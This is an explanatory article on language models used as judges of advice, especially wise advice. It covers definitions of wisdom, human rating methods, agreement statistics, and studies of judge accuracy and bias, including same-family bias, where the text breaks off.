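# Language models as judges of the wisdom of other models' advice

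## What does it mean for a language model to judge how wise advice is?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude whether to leave a job, how to tell a parent bad news, and what to do about a friend who drinks. These questions have no answer key, so a developer who wants to know whether one language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) advises better than another needs someone to read and rate the replies. Developers now use another language model for much of this work. Such a model, called a model judge, is prompted or trained to score or compare texts, in this case advice. It receives the question, one or more replies and some instructions, and returns a score or a choice, often with a written explanation.

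Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 and other models rate chatbots' answers to questions on topics such as writing, mathematics and general knowledge. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes scoring by model judges against written criteria as "now standard" for open-ended tasks.

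Little of this work is about judging wisdom. Most related studies measure how empathetic, safe or practical a counselling reply is, or how sound its moral reasoning is. These qualities overlap with wisdom, but a judge that rates one of them well may not rate wisdom well.

### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should lend her brother money for a third time. She has to weigh her savings against the relationship, and the two can't be measured on a common scale. She also has to guess how another loan, or a refusal, might change what she and her brother want from each other. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) calls such problems intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve them. It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems.

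Some of these abilities are what the group calls object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. Many are rules of thumb: family comes first; never lend what you cannot afford to lose. The trouble is that people have a great many such rules and the rules collide, as these two do. So a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies, which are ways of managing one's own thinking: looking for missing facts, choosing between rules that conflict, checking that the answer is not absurd. Johnson and colleagues list six:

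- intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and does not know
- epistemic deference, a willingness to defer to other people's expertise
- scenario flexibility, which means considering the various ways events could unfold
- context adaptability, which means noticing what makes this case like or unlike others
- perspective seeking
- viewpoint balancing, which means recognising and reconciling interests that differ

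When psychologists score features of this sort in what a person says or writes, they speak of wise reasoning.

Suppose the woman gets two replies. Reply A is a long, confident plan in five steps: fix a sum, draw up a written agreement, set a monthly repayment, decide what happens if he misses one, and tell the rest of the family. Reply B is three sentences long. It asks what happened to the first two loans and what she wants from the relationship with her brother, and adds that the answer depends on both. On the account above, reply B shows more wise reasoning because it asks for facts that reply A assumes. Reply A may still be more useful to her if her brother needs an answer tonight.

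Not every researcher accepts this definition. Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* reports that the sociologist Monika Ardelt thinks Igor Grossmann, one of the psychologists behind the Johnson paper, left out something important by excluding emotional skills. Her own wisdom scale includes compassion. Johnson and colleagues partly agree, noting that most models of wisdom treat concern for others and the common good as central. The disagreement matters for rating advice because raters who look only for wise reasoning would overlook reply B's kindness, while those who look only for empathy would give it no credit for admitting ignorance.

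Johnson and colleagues also hold that an evaluation of wisdom must judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. An answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons. "Don't lend it" might come from careful thought about this brother or from a stock phrase about money and family. If he happens to repay the third loan, that does not show that lending was wise. Reasoning is hard to judge in a language model, because models tend to make up explanations of their answers after the fact, according to evidence that Johnson and colleagues cite. A judge that reads a reply, or even the reasoning written out before it, is scoring the written reasoning, which may differ from whatever produced the advice.

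### How people rate wisdom

Asking people how wise they are is a poor way to measure wisdom. Wisdom includes humility, so wise people may underrate themselves, while foolish people who cannot see their weaknesses overrate themselves. The main alternative is for trained raters to score a participant's reflection on a dilemma.

The psychologist Paul Baltes started this line of work in Berlin in the 1980s. His team asked people to think aloud about invented cases, such as how to counsel a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry right away. They scored each answer from 0 to 7 on five criteria: knowledge of life and human nature, strategies for handling life's problems, awareness that people hold different values, awareness that priorities shift with context, and tolerance of uncertainty. According to Knowable Magazine, high scorers saw more than one possible response and raised questions about consequences,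 while others simply told the character what to do. Reply B would have had a fair chance of scoring well on these criteria.

In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues used a stricter procedure. Each participant recalled a recent conflict or irritating encounter, reflected on it for at least thirty seconds and wrote at least a paragraph about it. Two raters, who knew neither the hypothesis nor which training the participant had received, scored the response on five themes: intellectual humility, recognition that the world changes, other people's perspectives, the search for a compromise, and the resolution of the conflict. They scored a theme 1 if it was absent, 2 for one passing mention, 3 for several, 4 for one mention developed in depth, and 5 for two or more developed in depth. They settled disagreements by discussion.

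The raters had few disagreements to settle, partly because they were counting mentions and noticing depth, which two careful people can do in much the same way. A machine could plausibly do it too. But a writer can raise these scores without much wisdom. Adding "I may be wrong" and "he may see it differently" is enough to move two of them from 1 to 2. The scores also describe the text more than its author, since the same person's results in two sessions several weeks apart correlated at only 0.48.

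Human ratings of wisdom can also rise with the length of an answer. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017), Michigan adults discussed letters to the "Dear Abby" advice column about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. Trained coders scored the transcripts for wise reasoning from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). Longer answers scored somewhat higher, by about 0.2 on the standardised scale for every hundred extra words. This doesn't prove bias, because people who talk longer may have more to say. But the human scores that researchers use to check a model's judgments may themselves be biased towards length.

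All these studies score a person's reflections. The nearest precedent for scoring advice is *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a brain-imaging study in which 52 young Chinese adults advised strangers on four dilemmas, including a friend's betrayal of a secret. Two raters practised on sample transcripts until they agreed well, then scored each piece of advice from 0 to 4 for humility, flexibility (staying open to other possibilities) and perspective-taking. Average scores were low, at about 1.3 for flexibility, 0.5 for perspective-taking and 0.4 for humility. These advisers hardly ever admitted the limits of what they knew, so a chatbot's reply would need only a little explicit modesty to outscore most of them on humility.

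Johnson and colleagues propose applying the method to machines by writing new, detailed dilemmas, putting them to a model, and having human raters score its reflections on criteria fixed in advance. They would also let other models score the reflections, but only "if their scores converge".

### Why developers replace human raters

The first reason to use language models as judges is that they save money and time. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly". A developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model on thousands of questions, which would produce too many answers for any panel of counsellors to judge. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, compared several models at deciding whether a response met each item on an expert's checklist. The most accurate model scored 77.5 on a 100-point accuracy measure and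 cost $156.12 to run. The researchers used a freely available model that scored 76.3 and cost $1.91.

Qualified raters are also scarce. *HeartBench* (2025), which tests models' emotional and social skill in conversation, had human experts score 30% of its material and used a model judge for scoring at scale. Even when experts are available, they often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to mental-health messages on eight qualities, including empathy and likely harm but not wisdom. Their ratings diverged badly, even though they used the same detailed instructions and had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

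One of the eight qualities was whether the reply kept to proper boundaries, and the psychiatrists disagreed about what that required. One gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so scored 332 of the 360 replies at 2 out of 5. A colleague accepted replies that suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. When that colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of cases. More practice probably would not have resolved this disagreement, because the two had different views of what a chatbot should do. Similarly, the six senior clinicians in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) agreed only weakly on the quality of diabetes counselling answers, and least of all on clinical accuracy.

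Using a model as the judge does not resolve the disagreement, because its instructions and training favour somebody's standard, perhaps the strict psychiatrist's or the lenient one's. One model with one set of instructions gives fairly steady scores, which is appealing when people disagree, but that steadiness hides the choice of standard.

### Three ways to use a model as a judge

In the simplest form of judging, the judge sees one question and one reply and returns a single score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt for rating a response from 0 to 100, considering its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and returning only the number. Reply A should do well under this prompt because it is organised and thorough, whereas reply B gives no recommendation on whether to lend the money. The prompt doesn't mention wisdom, so a judge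 that followed it faithfully could give the wiser reply a lower score.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. The same paper's pairwise prompt permits a tie only when the two are "truly indistinguishable". Comparison suits fine distinctions, which Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss. They also expect single scores to shift more than comparisons when a developer changes the judge model. But comparing every pair requires many judgments, since ten replies make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Picking the better reply also doesn't show whether either one is good.

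A rubric is a written list of criteria and score levels for the rater to apply. Here is how a judge might score the two replies on the three criteria that Hu and colleagues gave their human raters, with invented scores:

| Criterion, scored 0 to 4 | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Humility: admits the limits of what the adviser knows | 0 | 3 |
| Flexibility: stays open to other possibilities | 1 | 2 |
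| Perspective-taking: considers how things look to the person in the dilemma | 0 | 2 |

The order of merit has reversed, and neither the replies nor the judge has changed. Only the instructions have.

Rubrics are spreading fast, partly because developers use them to train models as well as to test them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing attention to their value in fields where answers are hard to verify, and advice is such a field. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), for example, a Gemini model scores responses from 1 to 5 on comprehension, capability, tone, honesty and harm, with a description of each score level. Before scoring, the judge must list the constraints in the user's message, and it may penalise a response only for advice that conflicts with something on that list. In the loan example, this rule would stop a judge from marking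 a reply down over a debt that the woman never mentioned. Other rubrics, such as the one in *HeartBench*, use yes-or-no items instead of a scale.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that ambiguous wording and thin coverage in a rubric can produce score differences unrelated to how well a model reasons. If the only item for the loan question were "addresses the risk of non-payment", reply A would pass, and reply B might fail even though its question about the first two loans is about that risk.

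Developers can combine these forms, for instance by giving a rubric to a judge that compares pairs. Zheng and colleagues also describe giving the judge a reference answer, which helps with mathematics, but nobody can write a definitive one for the loan question. Features such as the order, length or authorship of the replies can distort every form of judging.

### What "agreement" means

Researchers test whether a model judge can substitute for human raters by comparing its ratings with a human anchor, a set of human ratings used as the standard. They report the match in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

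Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, is inflated when the raters share a habit. Suppose a person and a model judge compare the same 100 pairs of replies. Each picks the longer, more confident reply in 70 pairs, and they agree on 72 pairs. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked the longer reply in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and the shorter one in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would have agreed on 58% by chance.

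Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the two raters had a kappa of one third.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *HeartBench* reports that its judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 87% of rubric items, before any such correction. That would correspond to a kappa of 0.74 if the judge and the experts each passed half of the items, but only 0.28 if they each passed 90%. *HEARSAYBENCH* reports a kappa of 0.81, measured after its developers had revised the rubric over several rounds until the judge and human annotators agreed closely.

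For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or from error. Jafari and colleagues found an overall ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist, so about 27% of the variation came from real differences between the replies. By the convention they follow, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

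Averaging several raters raises the ICC because their individual quirks partly cancel out, so readers need to know whether a study reports the ICC for a single rater or for an average. For the mean of the three psychiatrists, it was 0.525. The ICCs in Hu and colleagues' study of advice ran from 0.63 to 0.92 for the average of two raters, which converts to about 0.46 to 0.85 for a single rater. That is still well above the psychiatrists' single-rater ICC. Hu and colleagues' raters, who had practised on three narrow features of wise reasoning, agreed better than experienced clinicians who brought their own views of good care to the task. This is some reason to think that wise reasoning, defined narrowly enough, gives a model judge a usable target.

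Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the replies, ignoring the scores themselves. The most common kind, Spearman's, runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical order). Grossmann and colleagues used a related measure, Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and so gives larger numbers. Their values above 0.84 for two raters correspond to a Spearman correlation above roughly 0.68. Rank correlation does not show whether one rater is more lenient than the other. If a person scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a model judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is perfect and the raw agreement is zero. That judge is good enough for a developer who only wants the best of the three replies, but not for one who has to decide whether any of them is fit to send to the woman with the brother.

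## How closely do model judges agree with people who rate advice?

Model judges agree closely with people on narrow criteria that a rater can check against the text, and less closely on broad or emotional ones. They also agree with people more closely when ranking chatbots than when scoring single replies. Most of this evidence comes from counselling. Two studies address wisdom more directly, but neither had a model rate advice written for a particular person.

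### Wise reasoning and proverbs

*Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) compared expert coders with several models, including GPT-4, on accounts in which 347 Canadian and American adults reflected on a conflict at work. The experts and the models classified each account for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise. The models agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, and the median Cohen's kappa across the top models was 0.80. The best models did somewhat worse on intellectual humility.

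One of the two best classifiers was far smaller than GPT-4. It combined RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had tuned on emotional text, with a simple statistical classifier. So the task probably depends more on recognising certain kinds of sentence than on good judgement. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the study is out of date as a measure of what models can do. It still shows that software can find signs of wise reasoning in a person's story once experts have defined them.

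Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026), in *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, had Gemma 3, a freely available Google model, rate material closer to advice: 49,528 English-language proverbs. The model answered ten questions about each proverb. One was whether the proverb guides action at all, and the other nine were about which way it leans, for example towards risk or caution, trust or suspicion, autonomy or compliance. Two trained research assistants answered the same questions about 500 of the proverbs, chosen at random.

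On every question, the model's ratings correlated more strongly with the average of the two human assistants' ratings than the assistants' ratings did with each other. A model can get this result by rating more consistently, without understanding the proverbs better than people do. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the nine questions over all the proverbs, the assistants' averages correlated more strongly with each other (0.84) than the model's did with the human averages (0.74).

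The model and the assistants disagreed mainly about values on which proverbs contradict one another. The assistants thought that proverbs lean towards hierarchy and self-interest. The model rated them as neutral or slightly in favour of other people's interests, and also as favouring autonomy, which the assistants did not. Nobody in the study rated whether a proverb's advice was good. "Look before you leap" favours caution, but a judge of wisdom would have to decide whether caution suits the person asking.

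### Counselling replies

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, the earliest of the counselling comparisons. Each group read 25 questions from its own field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

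The judge agreed with the psychologists 60% of the time and with the dietitians 64% of the time. The psychologists agreed with one another 72% of the time, and the dietitians 75%. These figures include agreement by chance. If chance agreement was 50%, the judge's kappa with the psychologists, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20, less than half the psychologists' kappa of 0.44 with one another.

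The written explanations suggest why. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it offered a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the instructions. It also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, whereas the experts wanted answers that a worried client could take in.

Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its overall agreement by four percentage points in each field. But its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%. These percentages are each based on only about ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

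Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are specific. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into first-person messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Psychologists and psychiatrists then helped them write seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered all seven questions for the 64 replies (448 verdicts each), and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.80. They settled their differences by discussion, and the researchers compared the answers of three model judges with the agreed answers.

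Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. Gemini therefore agreed with the consensus almost as closely as the two people had agreed with each other before their discussion. Agreement varied widely between questions. On whether a reply failed to refer the user to a professional, Gemini matched the consensus perfectly, with a kappa of 1.00. The majority verdict of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on that question, but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the delusion.

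A rater can answer the referral question by looking for one sentence, but judging embellishment takes more interpretation. One user wrote of having the power to grant wishes and of green shadows that wanted to steal it. Llama, one of the chatbots, advised building a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the nature of the powers. That reply is easy to classify as embellishment, but many others fall somewhere between acknowledging a fear and adding to the story behind it.

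Reese and colleagues contrast their results with those of Park and colleagues, who found very little agreement between model judges and people on mental health replies. They suspect that Park's ten-point scale and broad criteria caused the low agreement. In Reese's study, each criterion was tested on only 64 replies, so a few changed verdicts could shift its kappa considerably. The two human raters also had no clinical training, so the judges agreed with careful lay people applying clinicians' rules.

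A rubric for wise advice would include both kinds of criteria. "Does the reply ask what happened to the first two loans?" is similar to the referral question, and a judge could probably answer it reliably. "Does the advice fit this woman and this brother?" is more like the question about embellishment.

### Ranking chatbots and scoring replies

How a judge ranks replies is separate from how generously it scores them, and the largest of the counselling studies measured both. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 counselling exchanges, each with one human reply and nine from chatbots. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities without knowing who had written them. Four model judges did the same: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

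The researchers used two versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient. A constant gap between two raters lowers the absolute-agreement version but doesn't affect the consistency version. If a judge gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 where a person gives 1, 2 and 3, consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 0.33. The table gives the range across the four judges, and the last column shows how far each judge's average score was above the experts'.

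| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge minus experts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
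| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

The gap between ranking chatbots well and scoring them accurately is clearest for empathy. All four judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the experts did, but each scored them more than half a point too high on a five-point scale. In one exchange with a person troubled by negative thoughts about their body, the human score for empathy was 3 for six of the nine chatbot replies, while GPT-4o and Gemini gave all nine a 5. A developer who knows how much a judge overscores can subtract that amount, but this won't recover differences between replies that all received the top score.

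The judges agreed least with the experts on safety, even in how they ranked the chatbots. One reason may be that the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots were close together, ranging only from 4.46 to 4.96. But narrow ranges can't fully explain the low figures. The experts' scores for relevance and understanding covered almost identical ranges, yet two of the four judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini, matched the experts' rankings considerably better on understanding than on relevance.

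The researchers computed these coefficients after averaging each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 exchanges, which removes most of the noise but leaves only nine chatbots to rank. With so few, the estimates are imprecise. Claude's consistency of 0.91 for empathy, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. The judges were much less accurate on single replies. Their empathy scores were typically off by just over one point, so a reply that the experts scored 3 could easily get a 4 or a 5.

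Other studies show the same gap between averages and single cases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed on which of three set-ups produced the best reasoning, but on individual cases each judge's scores correlated with the average of three human annotators at only 0.16 to 0.33. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of how chatbots behave. On single replies, the correlation was 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. Averaging the ratings for each chatbot improved agreement substantially. Neither study rated advice, but both suggest that a judge good enough to choose between two versions of a chatbot may not be good enough to decide whether to send a particular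 reply to a user.

Even the ranking can fail when there are few replies to average. Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, had seven models write fictional therapy sessions and took five from each. Two psychotherapists scored the therapist's part in all 35 sessions on nine skills, such as paraphrasing and emotional validation, for a maximum of 18 points. Their averages ranged from 11.3 to 15.3, while four model judges using the same criteria gave scores near the maximum.

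The judges ranked Nemotron, an Nvidia model, second of the seven models and Qwen 2.5 in the bottom two. The psychotherapists ranked Nemotron sixth and Qwen 2.5 tied with another model for second. Five sessions per model is too few to tell which ranking is right, and the psychotherapists agreed only moderately with each other (an ICC of 0.45). Still, the four judges' scores correlated more closely with one another than with the psychotherapists' scores.

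Some judges also score more generously than others. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, had newer models rescore mental health replies that older judges had already scored. GPT-4.1 gave lower marks than GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower marks than the original Gemini Pro, with some of the largest drops on empathy and active listening. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an older chatbot called Samantha an average of 2.7 out of 10 for overall quality, while Llama 3.3 gave it 7.7. The two judges broadly agreed on which chatbots were strong or weak, but with a pass mark of 5, Samantha would fail under Gemini and pass under Llama. The study compared the judges with each other and not with people, so it doesn't show which judge's scores are right, or whether newer judges come closer to human standards.

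### What agreement can prove when people disagree

Suppose a judge's scores correlate with a psychiatrist's at 0.5. Whether that is poor or excellent depends on how consistent the psychiatrist is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the relation in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first scores × reliability of the second scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not due to random error. The true correlation is the correlation there would be without random error. Because reliability is never more than 1, random error pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

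Suppose two counsellors score the same replies for exactly the same quality, but half of the variation in each one's scores is random error. The true correlation between their scores is 1, but the observed correlation is 1 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50. The average of their scores has a reliability of 0.67.

Suppose a model judge is added to this example. It is very consistent, with a reliability of 0.95, but its standard for good advice differs somewhat from the counsellors', so its true correlation with the quality they are looking for is only 0.80. Its observed correlation with their average is 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.67) = 0.64. This is higher than the 0.50 between the counsellors, even though both counsellors' standards are closer to that quality than the judge's is. Any judge with this reliability and a true correlation above 0.63 would appear to beat the counsellors.

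This explains how Gemma could match the average proverb rater better than the two raters matched each other. Averaging over hundreds of proverbs removed most of the random error on both sides, which also removed the model's advantage. The averages cover only nine questions, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.84 could be due to chance. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result for business decisions. Its judge correlated with the average of 16 experts substantially better than pairs of those experts correlated with each other. An average of 16 people contains very little random error, so the formula predicts this result even for a judge whose standard for a good decision differs moderately from the experts'.

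Comparing the judge with one counsellor at a time is fairer but doesn't remove the problem. The judge in the example would correlate with a single counsellor at 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.5) = 0.55, which is still above 0.50, only because its ratings are steadier. To find the true correlation, a researcher has to divide the observed one by the square-root term, which requires ratings of the same replies from at least two people.

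The formula also limits how well any judge can do. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had an ICC of 0.269 individually and 0.525 as an average. If those figures are taken as reliabilities, even a perfect judge would correlate with one psychiatrist at no more than √0.269 = 0.52, and with the average of all three at no more than √0.525 = 0.72. A judge that reached 0.5 with a single psychiatrist would therefore be doing about as well as possible. The psychotherapists' disagreement with each other probably also explains part of why the correlation in Vu and colleagues' study was weak. But random error does not explain the judges' overly high scores, because it scatters scores without raising their average.

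Disagreement among people doesn't explain all of the shortfall in ranking either. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture on three criteria. For task quality, the average correlation was 0.418 between a judge and a person and 0.474 between two people, so the judges reached 88% of the human level. On the other two criteria, which were more subjective, they reached only 58% and 66%. These percentages already allow for the lower agreement among people. If the judges had applied all three criteria equally well, more random error in the human scores would have raised the percentages, because it lowers the correlation between two people more than the correlation between a person and a consistent model. The judges must have scored the subjective criteria on a different basis than the people did.

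One remedy is to group replies by how far people agree about them, then compare judges with people inside each group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) did this for judges of code summaries and of the short notes in which programmers describe their changes. The usual method pools several people's ratings into one label per item and measures how often the judge matches it. The paper finds that when the raters disagree, this method often makes a judge appear to equal or surpass people. For advice, the group on which people split deserves the most attention. Most raters would condemn a reply that told the woman to steal from her brother, so a judge that does the same has passed an easy test. Choosing between a reply that gives her a firm plan and one that asks about the first two loans reveals more about a rater's idea of wisdom.

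### The alternative annotator test

Suppose a counselling service has three counsellors rating replies and wants to know whether a model judge could take over. Correlations don't answer that directly, because no particular value marks the point at which a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that gives a yes or a no. An annotator here is anyone who rates or labels items. The test runs as follows:

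1. At least three people and the judge rate the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher measures how closely the judge's rating matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the rating of the person set aside matches them.
3. The researcher works out the share of items on which the judge comes at least as close as that person, and the share on which the person comes at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
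4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then shows whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains.
5. The researcher repeats the comparison for each person and applies a statistical correction, since running several tests makes a false success more likely.
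6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the service tries this on 100 replies. The judge comes at least as close as the first counsellor on 75 of them, and the counsellor comes at least as close as the judge on 80, so the counsellor does slightly better. But the test subtracts the allowance for experts, 0.20, from the counsellor's 0.80, and the judge's 0.75 is significantly higher than the resulting 0.60 (p is about 0.01). If the other two comparisons come out the same way, the judge passes. With an allowance of 0.1, the test compares 0.75 with 0.70, and the judge fails (p is about 0.23). A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given what it saves, and whoever sets the allowance decides how much accuracy to give up for that saving.

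Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of human ratings. In the set closest to advice, four experts had assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four experts and passed, while the other four models failed. The experts had judged ten aspects of each reply. All six models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four. The models tended to fail on aspects that called for more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. When the allowance was 0.1 instead of 0.2, even the best model failed, however many items the researchers used.

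The test is harder to pass when the human raters disagree. If the remaining raters contradict each other, neither the judge nor the person set aside can match them consistently, so the statistics rarely show a clear winner. Calderon and colleagues see this as partly a virtue, since a failure can alert researchers to unclear instructions or unsuitable raters. But a model judging wisdom might also fail because people disagree about what is wise.

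A bigger difficulty for judging wisdom is that the test rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge, by their measure, always gives the majority's answer, or the average when the ratings are on a scale. If two counsellors prefer the five-step repayment plan and the third notices that nobody has asked about the earlier loans, the ideal judge sides with the two. They offer a variant for subjective tasks that gives weight to minority opinions, but a researcher would have to choose it in advance.

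### When the judge and the raters share a bias

Spearman's formula assumes that the judge's errors are uncorrelated with the raters' errors. If both favour the same feature, and it is unrelated to the quality of the advice, their agreement still rises. The raters' reliability doesn't reveal this, because a bias that all the raters share makes their scores more consistent and so counts as part of the quality they are measuring.

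Suppose the counsellors from the earlier example still correlate with each other at 0.50, but only half of the consistent part of their scores reflects how wise the replies are. The other half reflects how long the replies are, which is unrelated to wisdom. A judge that responds only to length would have a true correlation of 0.71 with the consistent part of the counsellors' scores. Its observed correlation with their average would be 0.71 × √(0.95 × 0.67) = 0.56. Because this is higher than 0.50, the judge would again appear to do better than the counsellors, even though its scores don't reflect wisdom at all.

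The proportions are invented, but the risk is real. Brienza and Grossmann's trained coders gave somewhat higher scores for wise reasoning to longer answers, perhaps because those answers contained more of it. Szymanski and colleagues found signs that judges share preferences with untrained people. They recruited ten lay people for each field to compare the same answers as the dietitians and psychologists. The lay people agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields, more often than the experts agreed with the judge or with each other. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, its agreement with the lay people fell to 76%.

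Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers tune their models mainly on the preferences of lay people, so the models learn to rate answers as lay people do. If so, a developer who checked GPT-4 only against lay raters would have concluded that it was an excellent judge of mental health answers, even though the psychologists who read the same answers agreed with it just 60% of the time.

Showing people a model's interpretation can also bring their ratings closer to the model's. The assistants in the proverbs study rated every proverb twice, the second time with a model-written explanation of its meaning. In the second round, they agreed more with each other and with the model. The explanations may have clarified obscure sayings, but they may also have drawn both assistants towards the model's reading. A developer who shows human raters the judge's reasons before they score risks influencing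 their ratings in the same way.

Researchers can test for a shared bias when they suspect a particular feature, such as length. They would compare replies of similar length and see whether the judge and the people still agree. In the invented example, the correlation of 0.56 would fall to about zero.

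## Do judges favour advice written by themselves or by related models?

Suppose a Qwen model wrote reply A, the five-step plan for lending the brother money, and a Llama model wrote reply B, the short one that asks about the first two loans. A larger Qwen model compares them and picks the plan. The plan may be better, which would make the verdict right whoever wrote it. But the judge may also favour answers from related models more than their quality justifies, which is called same-family bias. If the judge had written the plan itself, this bias would be called self-preference.

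Researchers have found that many judges favour their own answers and those of related models. These biases often amount to a few percentage points, but they vary widely between models, and some judges mark their own answers down. Most of the evidence comes from general prompts, such as requests for information or for a piece of writing. Two studies, one on health and one on child safety, come closer to advice, but neither measured wisdom.

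### Separating bias from quality

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured same-family bias in four freely available model families: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI. All four date from 2024, so today's judges may behave differently. Each family answered 194 general prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family then compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers, so self-preference could not affect the results.

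An answer earned 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If a judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, each answer got 0.5. The researchers averaged these points to measure each judge's support for each family. The two answers in a comparison always earn one point in total, so a judge's average across the four families is always 0.5.

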